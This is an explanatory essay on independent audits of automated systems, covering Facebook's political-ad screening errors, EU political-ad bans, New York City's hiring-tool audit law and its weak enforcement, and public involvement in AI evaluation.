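The rate of missed ads also depends on which ads are counted. In the United States, Facebook missed just under 1% of all ads from clearly political pages, but most of those pages had declared their ads, leaving nothing to detect. Of the 11,356 ads the pages failed to declare, Facebook caught 416, or 3.7%. Cybersecurity for Democracy, the New York University group behind part of the study, publicised a worldwide error rate of 83%. That figure covers only undeclared ads that either Facebook or the researchers considered political, so it leaves out millions of ordinary ads that Facebook correctly let through.

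A later European study, Bouchaud and Liénard's *Beyond the Guidelines* (2024), found a similar pattern across 16 countries, using data that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had to provide under EU law. More than 60% of the ads that Meta had moderated as political fell outside its own guidelines, and it had acted on only an estimated 7.7% of undeclared political ads.

### How the rules have changed

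In 2019 Facebook changed its policy to accommodate advertising by government bodies, the category in which the audit had found the most errors. Matias's team wrote that they could not confirm that their research had influenced the change, and that only a new audit could show whether the new policy worked. News reports about blocked government ads, including fair housing ads from the city of Houston, had also drawn attention to the problem.

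Meta's rules for American political ads still resemble those of 2018. For the 2026 midterm elections, Meta (2026) again required advertisers to complete an authorisation process and add a "paid for by" notice to ads about elections, politics or social issues. In February it announced that it would also block new ads on these subjects in the final week of the campaign, as in previous cycles. If Meta mistakes a new ad for a political one that week, the buyer has no quick remedy, because authorisation does not lift the block.

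Both companies have withdrawn from political advertising in the European Union. A regulation that took effect in October 2025 requires platforms to label and archive political ads and disclose their spending and targeting. Google announced its exit a year ahead, in Kroeber-Riel (2024), *An update on political advertising in the European Union*. Its *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) bars ads by or for political actors unless they are purely private or commercial. Meta's ban took effect on 6 October 2025 and also covers social issues. Meta called the regulation's requirements unworkable in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). It has since made an exception for election authorities that publish voting information, according to its *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*.

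The line between civic and political advertising matters more under a ban, because a false positive does more harm. An American shop can seek authorisation, but a European advertiser whose ad Meta classes as political can only appeal or give up. In *Meta and Google's Ad Ban Upends Political Campaigning in Europe*, Who Targets Me expected the bans to affect public bodies that advertise health programmes or the opening of a new park, which is similar to ads in the 2018 test.

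Recent tests of the bans have focused on political ads that the platforms failed to block. Before the Dutch local elections of March 2026, researchers at the University of Amsterdam checked about 7,000 ads on Facebook and Instagram by hand. More than 500 came from political parties or local candidates, Dutch News reported in *Meta's own ban on political advertising "is not working"*. Many had stayed online for almost a week. Meta replied that it was investigating and had already acted against some of the ads.

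Researchers at the Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory compared the platforms in the May 2026 Cypriot parliamentary election by searching the companies' ad libraries for the names of parties and all 753 candidates. Carolan reports in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (2026) that at least 2,457 political ads had passed Meta's checks and that Meta removed fewer than 1% of them while they were active. One candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. Within 30 hours of the researchers' meeting with Meta about the ads, there were 687 takedown notices.

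The Cypriot researchers found only one offending advertiser on Google, with 15 ads. They attributed the difference to Google verifying who is behind an account, whereas Meta appeared to judge each ad by its content. This is better evidence that Google's enforcement works than the fact that it blocked no ads in the 2018 audit, because the Cypriot researchers were looking for ads that Google should have stopped. But they did not test how many harmless ads either company blocked, so we can't tell from their results whether the 2018 error rates have risen or fallen.

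## Matias's case for independent audits

Meta and Google could estimate their own error rates by having staff recheck a random sample of past decisions. Outsiders can't because the companies hold the records, and the companies have little to gain from publishing their estimates. Matias bases his wider case for independent audits on this imbalance.

Any organisation that decides millions of cases will get some wrong, and Facebook conceded that its ad reviews would not be perfect. Advertisers see only the decisions on their own ads, and the public archives left out many of the ads needed to calculate an error rate. A company that searches for its own mistakes pays to produce evidence that critics and regulators can use against it. People the company does not control should therefore do the testing. They must also be able to repeat the tests, because a company can change its software or its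 instructions to staff without telling anyone.

The ad audit's error rate for Facebook went out of date a year later, when the company changed its policy on government ads. The team's software would make a second audit cheaper than the first.

### The submission to the White House

Matias and six co-signatories made the point about incentives in October 2022, when they wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was updating the national plan for AI research (Benesch, Geurkink and colleagues, 2022). They wrote for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a new group for people who study technology from outside the industry, at universities, newsrooms or nonprofits. They argued that a handful of companies control AI systems that shape public health, education and political debate, and that these companies exist to make money rather than to study their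 effects on the public. They added that researchers had tried for years to work with the companies, but many of the companies had made grand promises and then withheld essential information.

The signatories compared relying only on the companies' own research to trusting carmakers alone to test the safety of their cars. They wanted to keep the companies' research but make it part of a system of oversight that includes outsiders. The comparison works for incentives but understates how hard software is to test. A safety group can buy a car from a dealer without the maker knowing, and other cars of the same model will behave in much the same way. Testing Facebook's ad screening requires an account, which Facebook can close, and the screening may be different a week later.

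The submission made three recommendations. The government should increase its support for research independent of industry. It should help researchers obtain privacy-protected data and develop procedures for independent audits of AI systems already in use. And it should include researchers from civil society, news organisations and universities when it carries out the plan. Benesch and colleagues complained that existing programmes relied too much on the companies, citing an AI fairness research scheme that the National Science Foundation funded jointly with Amazon.

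The signatories cited the ad audit in a list of influential research by journalists, citizen scientists and civil society groups, though it fits that description only loosely because Princeton researchers led it. They were also asking the government to support their own kind of work, so evidence of what happens when the audited party stays in control makes their argument more persuasive, and some has since come from New York City.

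### New York's hiring law and "null compliance"

New York City's Local Law 144 restricts software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may use such a tool only if they ensure it has been audited for bias and give the required notices. They must hire an independent auditor every year, post the results on their website and tell applicants that they use the tool. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

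The audit compares how well applicants of different sexes and races do. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 45 of 200 women (22.5%). The women's impact ratio is 22.5 ÷ 30, or 0.75. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires the calculation but sets no minimum, so it does not stop an employer from publishing a ratio of 0.5 and still using the tool, although other discrimination laws apply.

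In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues, including Matias, examined how employers responded. They drew 391 employers at random from a longer list, mostly firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates. They recruited 155 students, who earned extra credit, from a large Cornell University lecture course and trained them for an hour. In October and November 2023, the students searched for the required documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the team had missed anything.

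Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both. The longer list also included employers whose reports the researchers had found in a pilot study, so the share with a report may be lower among similar employers. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The students often found nothing after clicking through 17 or more pages.

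The data can't show that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two firms can therefore use identical software and only one of them will need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets that test. Of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

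Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance. The absence of a report does not show whether an employer has broken the law, because outsiders don't know whether the law covers that employer. The employer may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit report that it has kept private or posted where nobody can find it. As with Facebook's archive, outsiders don't know the denominator, which here is the number of employers the law covers. The share of covered employers that had posted a report could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 18 with reports did.

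An employer with a bad result has a reason not to publish it. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant bring a much more expensive case. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, although the employer may have stopped using the tool. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports they found were below 0.8, which is consistent with employers hiding the worst results but also with most of the tools being fair.

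Wright and colleagues recommend that such laws cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. They also want employers to submit reports in a standard format to a public repository.

### Who controls the audit

In New York, the employer decides whether it needs an audit, chooses and pays the auditor, and in practice controls whether anyone sees the report. The law calls for an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still makes these decisions. Google and Facebook had no such control over the ad audit.

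However, a commissioned auditor can have much better data, such as records of real applicants, while Matias's team saw decisions only on the 477 ads it had submitted. The Cornell students could not have found discrimination by a hiring tool, because they tested whether employers disclosed their audits, not how the tools treated applicants.

The published reports make little use of this advantage. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every report they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although according to an industry report, more than 98% use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

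About 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That figure counts audits, whereas the nine in 386 that Wright and colleagues found counts individual ratios, and one report can list dozens. By this reference's own calculation, if those nine low ratios were scattered at random among the 13 distinct reports in the earlier study, about half of the reports would contain at least one.

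Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool assessed x applicants whose group is unknown, the true selection rate for any one group lies between

selected ÷ (applied + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x),

where "selected" and "applied" count the group's known members. Suppose a tool advances 90 of 200 women (45%) and 50% of men, a ratio of 0.9. If another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate falls to 90 ÷ 300, or 30%, and the ratio to 0.6. If the tool advanced all 100, the ratio rises to about 1.27. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they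 assumed the same mix of groups as among the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real hiring records, and 16% of reports did so. In some of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring.

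The city did little to correct these problems. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff in effect ran a small audit study of the complaints system by making test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. DCWP had also examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

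DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. A demonstration could show whether the law covers an employer that has posted nothing, which no website search can do. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* reported that the agency had gained staff, money and a research division under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had made algorithmic decisions an early focus.

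### Involving the people affected

Outside auditors can still measure the wrong thing. In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (2025), Matias and Megan Price argue that people with direct experience of an AI system should help design its evaluation, collect the data and interpret the results. Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that uses statistics to investigate human rights violations. In HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025), she explains that they wrote the paper because many scientists and developers thought public involvement was ethically right but feared it would make the science worse.

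The public can notice that a convenient measure is a bad one while an evaluation is being designed. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025) gives the example of researchers who use healthcare costs to judge whether AI improves patients' health. Costs are easy to track, but patients and their doctors could point out that costs also fall when sick people stop going to the doctor. Involving opponents early also helps because people who disagree about a system are more likely to accept a test's result if they commit to the test before they know the result. Matias and Price call this condition equipoise.

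Their best example of help with data collection comes from Chicago. The city's police published only their own summaries of complaints against officers until 2020, when a lawsuit by the Invisible Institute, a local nonprofit, forced them to release the text. Hundreds of volunteers read complaints and sorted them into categories, and researchers used the results to train a model that sorted the rest. The volunteers found complaints of sexual assault that the police had summarised as something more routine, such as an improper search. A model trained on the police's categories would probably have repeated that mistake. The volunteers also noticed how often people complained that the police had not responded to missing-person reports, which led to an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize.

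Public involvement can also help with interpretation, since people who know a system's effects may recognise a pattern that puzzles a statistician. HRDAG says public involvement helped correct for bias when the group and the American Civil Liberties Union evaluated a tool that had unfairly rated some Pennsylvania families as high risk.

These cases show that the public can catch errors that experts miss, but not how often it does. Several come from the authors' own projects, and success stories are more likely to be retold. A more convincing test would have two teams evaluate the same system, one with public involvement and one without, and compare their findings. The ad audit followed part of the advice to involve the public, since its types of ad matched complaints that advertisers had made in the press and volunteers collected the data.

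### Objections to testing from outside

Companies can block outside testers. Benesch and colleagues report that researchers who studied platforms with their own tools and accounts had their access revoked, citing an article by Laura Edelson, a co-author of the larger Facebook study. Matias's volunteers used real accounts, but they had no right to continue either. American law offers limited protection. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that researchers who planned to test hiring websites for discrimination using fictitious accounts would not commit a federal computer crime merely by breaking the sites' terms of use. A website can still close the accounts. The reply to this objection therefore depends on new law, and Benesch and colleagues pointed to several bills in Congress that would give researchers access to data. The European Union already has such a law,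 which Bouchaud and Liénard used to obtain Meta's data.

Relying on volunteers also limits how much an audit can test. A university class can help. In the New York study, 155 students with up to four employers each could make 620 searches in at most 310 hours. But this only works for tasks that people can learn quickly, and rare errors need far more tests. Testers would need about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error that occurs once in 1,000 decisions.

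Matias does not treat scale as the only goal. In *Khipus, Creativity, and Responsible Computing at Brown*, a December 2026 blog post about participatory research, Matias (2026) warned that technologies and safety schemes designed to apply everywhere lose local context. That is a good reason to run small studies with people who know a system well, but small samples still give less precise estimates than large ones.

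If researchers publish their methods, a company can learn to recognise the test. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution by measuring it on the road. An ad platform could similarly learn to approve anything that resembled a known test ad. Auditors can make this harder by using new templates and accounts for each test and publishing the details only afterwards, but other researchers can't check the method until then.

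Outsiders' tests show errors without showing the cause, and this is the limitation they can do least about. An error rate is still often enough to act on. A park service whose ads Facebook keeps blocking needs Facebook to stop, whatever the cause, and the company can look for the cause itself once it knows which ads are affected. But a regulator deciding whether Facebook should rewrite its rules or retrain its staff would need information from inside the company.

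*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal published in January 2026, starts from that need and argues that rigorous audits require deep access to companies' non-public information. This is clearly right for questions about causes or unreleased systems, since no number of test ads could have revealed Facebook's instructions to its moderators. But an auditor who depends on a company for access also depends on it for honest and complete information, and the New York reports show how poor the data can be when the audited party supplies it. Outside tests need less cooperation and measure what users experience. If insiders report that a system rarely makes mistakes and outside testers keep finding them, the disagreement shows where to look. Outside tests can be combined with inside access, and Benesch and colleagues asked for both access to data and independence from the companies.
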